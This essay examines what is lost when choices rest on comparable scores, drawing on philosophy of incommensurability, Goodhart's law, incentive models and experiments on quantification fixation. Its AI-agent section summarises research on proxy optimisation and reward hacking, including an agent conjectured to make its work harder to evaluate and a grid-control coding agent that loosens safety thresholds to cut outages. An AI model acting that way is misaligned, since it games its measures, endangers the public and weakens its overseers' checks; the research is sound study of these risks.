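# What is lost when every good must become a comparable attribute: evidence from rankings, hospital ratings, cost-benefit analysis and AI agents

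## What commensuration is, and what it means for a value to resist measurement

Commensuration is the comparison of different things by a common metric, which turns differences of kind into differences of amount. A price lets us compare a loaf with a haircut, and a benefit-cost ratio lets us compare the concrete in a dam with the floods the dam would prevent. The term comes from sociology, where researchers study commensuration as a form of power as well as a way of thinking. Philosophers have studied the related question of whether some values have any common measure at all. Both literatures bear on a widespread suspicion that anyone who chooses by comparing quantities will systematically neglect whatever is hard to quantify. The chooser might be a person, an institution or an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as buying or booking on a user's behalf. The suspicion is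 plausible, but it is an empirical claim and could be false.

Suppose a woman is choosing between two care homes for her father. Ashgrove is close by but expensive, and a little short of nurses. Beechfield is cheaper and better staffed, but an hour's drive away. When she visits at midday, she sees that the staff at Ashgrove eat with the residents, while the staff at Beechfield bring the trays and leave. That evening she draws up a table, scores each home out of ten on every row, and decides how much each row should count.

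| Attribute | Weight | Ashgrove | Beechfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 0.3 | 5 | 8 |
| Nursing hours | 0.4 | 6 | 8 |
| Nearness | 0.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Score | | 6.6 | 7.1 |

Each row is an attribute, a feature of the homes expressed in a form that lets her compare them. The weight is how much an attribute counts relative to the others, and the score is the single number she computes for each home from all of its attributes. Beechfield scores half a point higher, but the table has no row for lunch.

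She could add a row for company, score Ashgrove 9 and Beechfield 4, and shrink the other weights in proportion. Ashgrove then comes out ahead if company carries more than one eleventh of the total weight. But she can't tell from what she saw at lunch whether the right weight is a twentieth or a fifth.

Her calculation is a weighted sum:

S = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ... + wn·an

Here a1 to an are an option's marks on the n attributes, and w1 to wn are the weights. This is a compensatory rule, meaning that enough of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. The weights set the rate of exchange. Losing a point on attribute i lowers the score by wi, and gaining wi/wj points on attribute j restores it. In her table, one point of nursing trades for one and a third points of affordability, whether the nursing mark falls from 8 to 7 or from 2 to 1. A home with a nursing mark of 2 would therefore beat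 Ashgrove on the original three rows, by 6.8 to 6.6, if it earned full marks for affordability and distance. Most daughters would refuse that trade. To build the refusal into her method, she would have to add a floor, a minimum on one attribute that no amount of another can make up for, because a plain weighted sum doesn't have one.

Fees and nursing hours went into the table easily because somebody had already put them into a standard form. The political scientist James C. Scott calls this property legibility, meaning that an outsider (or now a machine) can read and compare something without local help. His Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), gives the example of a road between two Connecticut towns, Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work locally, but several other nearby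 towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears "I'm on the Durham Road" has to ask which one. State maps list the road as Route 77. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) likewise describes surnames, standard weights and land registers as grids that officials laid over local custom so that they could record and monitor it from the centre.

Something can be legible without being commensurated, as when a road number identifies a road without ranking it. But it is hard to commensurate something that hasn't first been made legible, and the lunch at Ashgrove is legible only to someone who was in the room.

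### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

People often explain the problem with lunch by saying that companionship and money are "incommensurable". The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) separates six meanings of the word in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. The distinction that matters most here is between values and the options that carry them.

Two values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of measurement. Nobody can say, for example, that fairness is twenty units more valuable than pleasure, or three times as valuable. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's definition is slightly stricter, requiring that no positive relation hold between them. Incomparability is always with respect to something, so two careers might be incomparable in terms of well-being even though one clearly offers more financial security.

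Chang shows that things can be compared even when they share no common unit. One can rank things first, second and third without any unit for the gaps between them, or judge that one is better by a rough amount that no precise number captures. In the oldest example, the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal, yet anyone can see that the diagonal is longer. So the daughter may be right that Ashgrove is better for her father, all things considered, even if no unit measures both nursing and company.

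Incommensurability does threaten the weighted sum. Adding marks across rows assumes that equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in value, so that a step from 4 to 5 equals a step from 8 to 9. It also assumes a true rate of exchange between rows. If the values have no common unit, no such rate exists, and the weights are stipulated. In that case, Chang argues, cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, cannot accurately measure what is at stake. She also notes that Aristotle, who thought money could not measure every value, hinted that a stipulated currency might still serve for practical purposes. Whether it does has to be checked case by case.

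The best-known reason for thinking that some options are incomparable is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the usual illustration, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in roughly these steps.

1. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better than the other.
2. Improve the legal career slightly, say with a small rise in pay. The improved legal career is better than the original one.
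3. The improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers had been exactly equal, anything better than one would have been better than the other. So they were not equal.

So neither is better, and the two are not equally good. Versions of this argument that concern preferences go back to the 1950s, when the decision theorist R. Duncan Luce credited one to Howard Raiffa.

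Some philosophers reply that one career is better, or the two are equal, and the person simply cannot tell which. Steps 1 and 3 would then describe only how the careers seem to compare. Ignorance surely explains some hard choices, since nobody knows at twenty how either life will go, but Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), denies that it explains the typical ones.

Others, most influentially John Broome, reply that "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs would not settle the question. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the clarinettist has the better life, in which case the premises of the argument are not strictly true. Broome's case rests on a technical principle to which critics have found counterexamples. The view is still attractive for a simpler reason: everyone already accepts that vagueness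 exists, so we don't need a new value relation to explain these comparisons.

In her own reply, Chang accepts the four steps but denies that they show the careers to be incomparable. She thinks that "better", "worse" and "equal" are modelled on numbers, and that things can compare in a fourth way, by being on a par. To argue for this, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to somebody plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. She argues that a single small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is itself vague. If so, the argument resembles the ancient puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from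 being a heap.

The dispute is unresolved, but it has practical consequences for scoring. One score can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, and if two scores tie, the smallest pay rise breaks the tie. A weighted sum therefore cannot represent the lawyer and the clarinettist as the small-improvement argument describes them. If the explanation is ignorance, that does no harm in principle, because there is a fact for the score to approximate. If it is vagueness, several sets of weights are equally defensible, and a careful chooser would try more than one. If the homes are on a par, Beechfield's half-point lead reflects no real overall advantage. Such false precision differs from neglect, because it can favour company at lunch as easily as count against it.

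### Four things that neglect can mean

The charge of neglect covers at least four different events, and evidence of one is not evidence of another.

The simplest is omission: the good has no row, so its weight is zero whatever the chooser thinks of it. Scott's example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials came to see the crown's forests as a single number, the revenue that timber and firewood could yield each year. That number had no place for the leaves that villagers used as fodder and thatch, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, or most of the plants and animals. Omission need not hurt at once. By Scott's account the forests that officials planted on this model gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century, before the soil wore out and growth declined steeply. (Scott admits to simplifying the history.)

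A good can also be underweighted, meaning that it is in the table but counts for too little. This is harder to establish, because if the values are incommensurable, there is no true weight to compare with the actual one. The fairest standard is usually the chooser's own judgement, reached in another way. If the daughter says that company matters more to her than price, but then chooses based on a small difference in fees, she has underweighted company by her own standard.

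Measurement can also cause reactivity, meaning that people change what they do because somebody is measuring them. France once taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, a sensible proxy for size that an assessor could count from the street. Peasants responded by building and renovating with as few openings as possible. This reduced their light and air, which came through the openings the state was counting. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate, but Scott writes that the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

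The strangest of the four is alteration by pricing, where putting a good on the common scale changes what it is. Raz asks how a person would feel if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. People usually respond with indignation, which Raz explains by constitutive incommensurability, the idea that refusing to trade some goods for money is part of having them. If Raz is right, adding a row to the table for such a good would not protect it and might damage it.

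A single case can involve several of these. The German foresters left most of the forest out of their calculations, then replanted what remained in straight rows, with one species to a stand, partly because that made it easier to count. People who choose by instinct also neglect things, and a daughter who was charmed at lunch might never have asked about the nurses. Neglect therefore counts against commensuration only if it is worse with the table than without it.

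### Why institutions want common numbers

The historian of science Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification a "technology of distance". People who know and trust each other can rely on tacit judgement, while numbers that follow public rules suit strangers. Institutions adopt such numbers mostly when outsiders don't trust them to use their own judgement.

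Porter's plainest example is tax. If a government set out guidelines and asked each citizen for a fair share, people would dwell on their hardships and on what they already do for society. The government could instead appoint wise accountants to tell each household what it owes, and Porter allows that they might do better than fixed rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and the public would soon suspect them of abusing their power. So countries end up with long tax codes, even though nobody believes these are perfectly just.

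Cost-benefit analysis developed under the same pressure. Engineers in the US Army Corps of Engineers, not economists, invented it as a political tool. From 1936 the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before anyone could authorise construction. Electricity companies and railroads, which saw the projects as government competition, sent people to congressional hearings to challenge the figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, caused worse trouble when it wanted to build the same dam as the Corps on the Kings River in California. The two agencies used different methods to count benefits and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. To avoid another one, the government moved towards uniform methods, which took away some of each agency's independence.

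The case for rule-bound measurement is moral as well as bureaucratic. In Porter and Florin's *The Greatest Number*, a published conversation, Porter says that rule-bound rigour "enforces a kind of equality", because nobody gets special treatment. If a few officials handed out welfare according to their own sense of need, he suggests, they might well favour the suffering they could see nearby. Even if every official meant well, the people who lost out would tend to be those whom others regard as different. The economist Brad DeLong makes a related point in a reply to Scott in Cato Unbound (2010). The late Roman countryside was barely legible to the emperor's officials, yet its tenants were not free, because landlords kept private soldiers who beat tenants who displeased them.

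These are strong reasons for wanting common metrics. Porter explains why people trust a number that anyone could have produced by following the rules, but a number can be fair in that sense and still be a poor measure. He describes how leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that published figures are often misleading without an expert's interpretation. They resisted the regulators' campaign for standard categories, but largely lost. An auditor may suspect that a firm with a healthy balance sheet is close to bankruptcy, but the printed accounts generally have no place for that opinion.

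## What optimisation does to a good that is left out of the score

The daughter's table could mislead her about Ashgrove and Beechfield, but it could change the homes themselves only if their managers knew about it. A manager at Ashgrove who learned that families compare fees and nursing hours could stop paying staff to sit down at lunch and use the money to cut fees.

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both describe this problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. His law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit to Keith Hoskin, and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald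 Campbell, adds a second harm. The more an organisation relies on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. Campbell thought that achievement tests were useful under normal teaching, but that once the scores became the goal, they would stop showing how much pupils knew and the teaching would get worse.

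Neither adage tells us which good will suffer, how badly, or when nothing will go wrong. For that we need a model.

### A worker with two tasks

The standard model of this problem comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). Its leading example is a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a standardised test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. The school values both, but it can only pay a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point of measured performance.

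The teacher puts more effort into basic skills until the extra bonus no longer makes up for the added strain or lost leisure. The effect on thinking skills depends on how the two tasks interact. They are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, for example because both tire the teacher, and complements if it makes the other easier. If they are substitutes, a bigger bonus for test results leads the teacher to put less effort into thinking skills.

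Suppose the test is free of random error, and the teacher would do some teaching of both kinds anyway. The best bonus is then

α = B1 − B2 · (C12/C22)

Here B1 is what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills, and B2 is the same for thinking skills. C12 and C22 describe how much harder extra effort on thinking skills becomes as the teacher puts more effort into basic skills and thinking skills, respectively. Their ratio is the amount of thinking effort the teacher drops for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the basic skills gained minus the value of the thinking skills lost. If a unit of basic skills is worth 3, a unit of thinking skills is worth 4, and each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking skills, the bonus should be 1. If it displaces three quarters of a unit, the bonus should be zero, even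 though the school wants more basic skills and can measure them perfectly. If the tasks are complements, so that more effort on basic skills also increases effort on thinking skills, the school should pay more than 3.

Holmstrom and Milgrom get a starker result for home remodelling. A homeowner can easily see whether a builder finishes on time, but can't easily measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder enjoys working up to a certain number of hours, doesn't mind how those hours are divided, and produces nothing of value without giving some attention to the qualities that are hard to measure. On a fixed wage, the builder will divide the hours as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder will spend all of the hours on finishing on time, so the best contract has no bonus.

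This argument depends heavily on the assumption that people do some good work unprompted. If the builder did nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would buy nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also concede that home-building contracts may lack penalties for lateness for a different reason, which is that the owners keep changing the design. Their evidence from sales is better. In the electronics industry, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff, whose incentives are usually weak, or used independent agents on commission.

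In the model, even a teacher who doesn't cheat will neglect whatever the test leaves out if she responds to the bonus. Some people do cheat, such as the teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography classes test answers to improve her performance rating.

### Ten hours and two goods

Suppose an agent has 10 hours to split between two goods, spending m hours on a measured good and u hours on an unmeasured one. The true value of the result is √m + √u, so each extra hour on a good adds less than the one before. The score is m alone.

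| Hours on m | Hours on u | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

When an agent starts with one hour on m and maximises the score, the score and the true value rise together until the split is even. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. The first hour past the even split lowers the true value by 0.02, and the last lowers it by 0.84. Somebody who checked on the agent halfway would probably conclude that the score was working.

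If the agent must spend at least 2 hours on u, it stops at 4.24. This recovers more than four fifths of the loss, even though the minimum is well below the ideal of 5. Someone must be able to tell whether the agent has spent two hours on u, which is easier than measuring u precisely but may still be hard.

The example also complicates Goodhart's law, because the score measures m perfectly throughout and only its connection with the true value breaks down.

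### When the omitted good falls to its minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this for AI systems. In their model, a person's utility rises with each of L attributes of the world. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a constraint limits which combinations are possible, so raising one attribute leaves less room to raise the others. The person gives an AI agent a stand-in objective, or proxy, that rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, where J is smaller than L. The agent then increases the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

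Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. The proof is short. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the room this freed to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy value, so the state would not be final.

Omitting a good from the score need not be disastrous, because the damage depends on how far that good can fall. In the ten-hour example u falls to zero, yet 71% of the best possible value remains. The second theorem gives two conditions under which the damage has no such limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns usually ensure. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Optimising an incomplete proxy will then eventually push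 the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes, as long as at least one is missing.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1, and if the other two stop at zero, utility is 14.1. The loss is 29%, as in the ten-hour example, which has the same form with two goods because the squares of √m and √u sum to 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell below its starting level in every case.

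The theorems assume a fixed proxy. Utility can keep improving if the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals and the agent neither wastes resources nor moves too fast. Each time, the person chooses the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require.

### When the omitted good survives

The first proof works only if taking something from u frees something for m. That is true of a fixed number of hours, but many goods are partly by-products of others. A nurse who spends longer with the daughter's father is also company for him. Suppose that each hour spent on m also produces as much u as some fraction of an hour spent on u.

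| Free u from each hour on m | Best possible value | Value with all 10 hours on m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 4.74 | 4.58 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | 5.40 | none |

Even a modest by-product removes most of the harm. When the by-product is above about 0.38, an agent that cares only about m does exactly what an agent with perfect values would do. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They argue informally that an unevaluated good will get too little effort unless it is perfectly correlated with an evaluated one, but the last row of the table is a counterexample.

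A reward can also increase the total effort. If paying for m leads a worker to put in 20 hours rather than 10, all on m and none on u, the value is √20, or 4.47, the same as the ideal split of 10 hours would produce (ignoring the burden of the extra hours on the worker). So evidence that people have neglected an unmeasured good doesn't establish that the measure did harm overall.

The damage also depends on how strongly the agent pursues the score. Wang and Huang use a number λ, between 0 and 1, for the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the user's actual goals, drives the agent's behaviour. They prove that any λ above zero distorts the allocation of effort, but the size of the distortion varies greatly. If we apply their formula to the ten hours, with both goods equally important, an agent with λ = 0.5 spends 8 hours on m and 2 on u, as it would under the floor. At λ = 0.9 it spends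 only about six minutes on u, and the value drops to 3.46.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also find that the degree of optimisation matters. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is told to minimise outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and risks a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't have done this. Their main theorem implies that making a fixed objective safe for a highly capable agent would take a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. But they also prove that an objective conveying very little of that information can still do better than acting blindly if the agent stays close enough to its default behaviour, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

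The pessimistic half of this is a less reliable guide to practice. The main theorem assumes that the agent can infer nothing about one outcome's value from another's. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not at all between them. Real preferences are more regular than either version assumes, and it is unclear how much of the bound would still hold for them.

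### When every good is in the score

Scoring everything may not be a workable remedy for omission. Wang and Huang think that evaluators of AI agents will fall behind as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need a separate check. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. The share of interactions that gets checked may therefore shrink, though this doesn't mean that the unchecked ones matter much. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. They call this the Campbell regime, because the agent would be degrading the measure.

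A complete list would not guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's 2026 objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers only proxies that leave attributes out, whereas a designer might include them all in a simplified form. Cross and colleagues respond with models in which the agent's values are wrong in some places rather than incomplete. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, with four possible outcomes. It values three of them exactly as its designers do but gives the fourth, a crash, the highest value. They prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, only complete agreement rules out every such agent. The proof concerns which agents are possible and leaves open how often training would produce one whose only mistake was about the worst outcome.

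Majka and El-Mhamdi model a chooser who accepts only options that score above a threshold, where the score equals true quality plus some error. The options already exist, so no hours move from one good to another. If quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more, raising the threshold keeps raising the expected quality of the accepted options, even though the correlation between score and quality among them fades towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. For example, if quality has a variance of 2, error has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, then at very high thresholds each extra point of score brings about two thirds of a point of quality.

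The outcome can be much worse when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. The options with the highest scores then tend to be those with the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, large errors accompany low quality, and the expected quality of the accepted options falls towards its minimum.

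The daughter used her table to choose between only two homes. An AI agent that used the same table to pick one home out of ten thousand would be much more likely to choose one whose marks were better than it deserved.

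## Experiments in which one attribute is a number and the other is not

The daughter could add a row for lunch to her table, next to the fees and nursing hours, without giving it a number. She might write "staff eat with the residents" for Ashgrove and "staff bring the trays and leave" for Beechfield. She would then see the difference in company when she chose, but she could still give it too little weight because it is described in words.

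Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?*, looked for this kind of underweighting in 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. (The lead author is Linda Chang, not the philosopher Ruth Chang.) They preregistered every experiment, recording their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data.

In the first experiment, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Milton cost $100 a night and had three stars, while Hotel Luxe cost $400 and had five. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two formats. Half saw the prices in dollars and the ratings as shaded stars. The other half saw the ratings as 3.0 and 5.0 and the prices as shaded cash symbols, one for Milton and four for Luxe. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so the symbols carried the same information as the numbers. When the ratings were numeric,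 51.6% chose Luxe, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numeric. This gap implies that at least about 19% of participants would have chosen a different hotel if they had seen the other format.

The same thing happened with very different choices. Each option below is better than its rival on one attribute and worse on another. The figures are the percentages of people who chose each option.

| Option | Its strong point is numeric | Its weak point is numeric |
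|---|---|---|
| Better-rated but dearer hotel | 51.6 | 33.0 |
| Intern with the better management grade but worse calculus grade | 83.8 | 68.9 |
| Better-connected but less sustainable conference venue | 78.0 | 60.8 |
| Cheaper but more distant restaurant | 85.4 | 59.4 |
| Used car in better condition but less safe | 62.8 | 23.6 |

The effect was largest for used cars. One car scored 91 out of 100 for condition and 74 for safety, and the other had the same scores reversed. When condition was shown as a number and safety as a green bar, most people chose the less safe car.

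Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation. The format changed a minority of choices, and most people picked the intern with the better management grade in both versions. In most of the experiments, there was also no independent way to tell which attribute deserved more weight. Some accounts of the effect go too far. Flam (2024) wrote in a newspaper column, *Trying to quantify everything is hurting our decisions*, that people rank fairly trivial attributes above more relevant ones if the trivial ones come as numbers. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Numbers Drive Behavioral Decision Making*, numbers "consistently crowded out" stars, bars and words.

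### A baseline for the distortion

Swapping the formats shows that the format affects people's choices, but not which version distorts them. To find out, Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to imagine promoting one of two software engineers. The first was 95% likely to advance through the ranks and 70% likely to stay with the firm. The second was 80% likely to advance and 90% likely to stay. In the verbal versions, "almost certain" replaced 95% and "likely" replaced 70%, and participants could see what each phrase stood for.

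| What the participants saw | Chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| Both attributes as numbers | 27.9% |
| Both attributes in words | 32.7% |
| Only advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only retention as a number | 21.8% |

The first two results are statistically indistinguishable. They show how people weigh the two goods when neither has an advantage in presentation, a baseline that claims of underweighting usually lack. In that case, about 30% prefer the engineer with more potential. When only loyalty is described in words, 44% do, so loyalty loses weight even though everyone could see it and knew what the words meant.

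The same baselines also support measurement. People who saw only numbers made much the same choices as people who saw only words, so the distortion came from mixing the two. A daughter who could honestly put a number on company might choose better than one who left it as the only row described in words.

The effect persisted when real money was at stake. In one experiment, people hired one of two online workers and earned five cents for each trivia question that the worker had answered correctly. They knew only each worker's scores on a maths game and an angles game. People chose the worker who was better at maths 66.5% of the time when the maths scores were numeric and 54.5% of the time when the angles scores were numeric. Maths scores were the better guide to trivia, so people chose better when those scores were numeric. Those who saw numeric angles scores instead earned about 6% less.

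In another experiment, conducted in person, 701 people chose which of two environmental charities would get a dollar. One charity had better finances and the other had a better internal culture. The charity with better finances got 56.7% of the donations when the financial scores were numeric and 41.4% when the culture scores were. A nationally representative sample of 602 Americans showed a wider gap, 56.0% against 25.9%. Chang and colleagues also advertised a vote on Facebook and Instagram over which charity should receive $1,000, without telling voters that it was an experiment. The gap was 13 points in the expected direction, but chance could not be ruled out because only 236 people voted, far fewer than the 1,000 the researchers had hoped for.

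### Why the number gets more weight

One innocent explanation is that people take a number as a hint that an attribute matters, since somebody took the trouble to measure it. To test this, Chang and colleagues showed 500 people a blank restaurant listing, with either the cost or the distance set out as a number, and asked which of the two mattered more. Cost was chosen by 72.4% of people when cost was the numeric attribute and by 76.4% when distance was. The difference is small enough to be chance, and it runs in the opposite direction from the one the hint explanation predicts. However, the test relies on what people say matters to them, and somebody could respond to a hint without being able to report it.

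Another explanation is that words and pictures are vaguer than numbers, which would make it sensible to rely on the numbers. This explanation has some merit outside the laboratory. In *Words or Numbers?*, a 2025 experiment, people priced lotteries after learning the chance of winning as either a percentage or a phrase. For one lottery with a high chance of winning, the most common price among people who saw the percentage was 150 pence, exactly what the lottery was worth on average. The prices set by people who saw the phrase were more scattered, and the scatter remained after the researchers allowed for differences in how people read it.

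But vagueness can't explain the result of the promotion experiment, where participants had a translation of every phrase. The effect was also just as large when Chang and colleagues replaced a restaurant price of $35 with a range of $25 to $45. They also asked some people whether the gap between two numbers was bigger than the gap between two bars. More than three quarters correctly answered that the gaps were equal, and drawing attention to this made no detectable difference to their later choices.

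They attribute this to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and how easy it feels, to use information to judge differences. Subtracting $100 from $400 takes one step, but comparing "excellent" with "moderate" takes at least two, because people first have to convert the words into quantities.

To test this, the researchers made the numbers harder to compare for some participants. People voted on two plans for a park, one with more benefit to the community and the other more efficient. With round scores such as 75/100 and 25/100, the more beneficial plan got 84.1% of the votes when benefit was shown as a number and 75.0% when efficiency was. Other participants saw the same scores as 51/68 and 23/92, and the plan's share was 72.7% when benefit was the number and 78.4% when efficiency was, so the advantage of being shown as a number reversed slightly.

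A second version of the experiment replaced 90/100 and 75/100 with 63/70 and 39/52, whose top numbers are further apart. The effect still shrank, which makes it less likely that the fractions in the first version simply misled people because 51 and 23 look closer together than 75 and 25. But it shrank only from about 34 points to 25, so fluency is probably just part of the explanation.

The bias was stronger among people who felt more comfortable with numbers, which fits the same account. In the representative sample, each extra point on a six-point scale of this comfort widened the gap between the two versions by about ten percentage points. Skill on a short maths test made no detectable difference.

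All 21 experiments come from one team, and in most of them online participants spent two or three minutes on a choice with little or nothing at stake. A more serious limit for the daughter is that every non-numeric attribute in these experiments stood for a score. A bar that is 80% full, for example, is another way of writing 8 out of 10. Lunch at Ashgrove, which has no underlying score, might lose even more weight than the bars did, since nobody could give her a key for translating it, or it might lose less, because she saw it happen. Chang and colleagues point out that one victim's story moves people more than statistics about thousands, and they suggest that the bias could vanish or reverse where numbers seem distasteful, as in choosing a romantic partner.

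### Numbers that nobody can judge alone

Older experiments show that a numerical attribute can also have less influence than a non-numerical one. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the dictionary with 10,000 entries tended to offer more.

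Hsee's explanation is that attributes differ in evaluability, meaning how easily someone can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with half as many.

If that is right, teaching people the scale should make the number affect their judgments more. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%, and the other held 20 discs and had a rating of 0.01%. A lower rating is better. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices students would pay.

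| What the students knew | Clearer sound, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Saw both players | $228 | $204 |
| Saw one player | $212 | $256 |
| Saw both, and knew the usual range of distortion | $222 | $186 |
| Saw one, and knew the usual range of distortion | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared once the students knew that most players fell between 0.002% and 0.012%. Both attributes were numbers throughout, so expressing an attribute as a number does little to help people judge it if they don't know what a good value is.

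In many of their experiments, Chang and colleagues gave participants the range or a translation of the numbers, and they usually showed the options side by side, so their results concern numbers that people could already judge. They propose adding comparison fluency to the theory as a further influence on evaluability, because people may be able to judge an attribute but still find it harder to judge than the other one.

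Hsee's work also suggests that comparison can improve a choice. A music student probably should prefer the dictionary with twice the entries, but has to compare the two to see that. In Hsee (1998), people who judged one set of dinnerware at a time preferred 24 intact pieces to a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw the sets side by side preferred the larger one. If the daughter had visited only Ashgrove, a figure for nursing hours would have meant little to her, and she might have decided based on the friendly lunch. Her table helps her judge the nursing hours, though it may also lead her to give them too much weight.

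### Formulas against experts

The strongest evidence in favour of tables comes from studies that compare formulas with experienced judges. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early ones in a 1954 book, and dozens more followed. In a typical study, a clinician and a formula use the same information about the same people to predict something the researchers can check later. The clinician thinks the case over, perhaps with colleagues, while the formula applies fixed rules. Grove and Meehl counted 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that the formula almost always did at least as well. A later meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in a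 third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) distinguishes proper linear models, whose weights are fitted to predict the outcome as well as possible, from improper ones, whose weights are chosen some other way. Improper models also beat intuition, even when they weighted every attribute equally. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts making high-stakes judgements should sometimes rely on a formula that a bright eight-year-old could work out.

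Critics usually reply that comparing a formula with human judgment favours the formula, because the outcome being predicted is itself a measurement. Dawes likewise limits his claim to predicting numerical outcomes, such as a graduate student's grade average, from numerical information. If an admissions tutor passes over an applicant likely to earn high grades for one with more original ideas, the choice counts as an error in the study, even if the tutor has chosen the better scholar.

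This reply is right about the scope of the evidence, but it doesn't excuse the experts, who were trying to predict the measured outcome and often did worse than simple arithmetic. Some of the outcomes were also less crude, such as faculty ratings of new PhDs, which can reflect originality if the professors notice it. Dawes tried to predict marital happiness by subtracting the number of arguments a couple had from the number of times they had sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells the result: the score was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and positive for 28 of the 30 happy ones. The sample was tiny, though later small studies agreed. Harford adds that researchers should ask couples about their happiness before they start counting, because one woman decided to file for divorce after doing the calculation.

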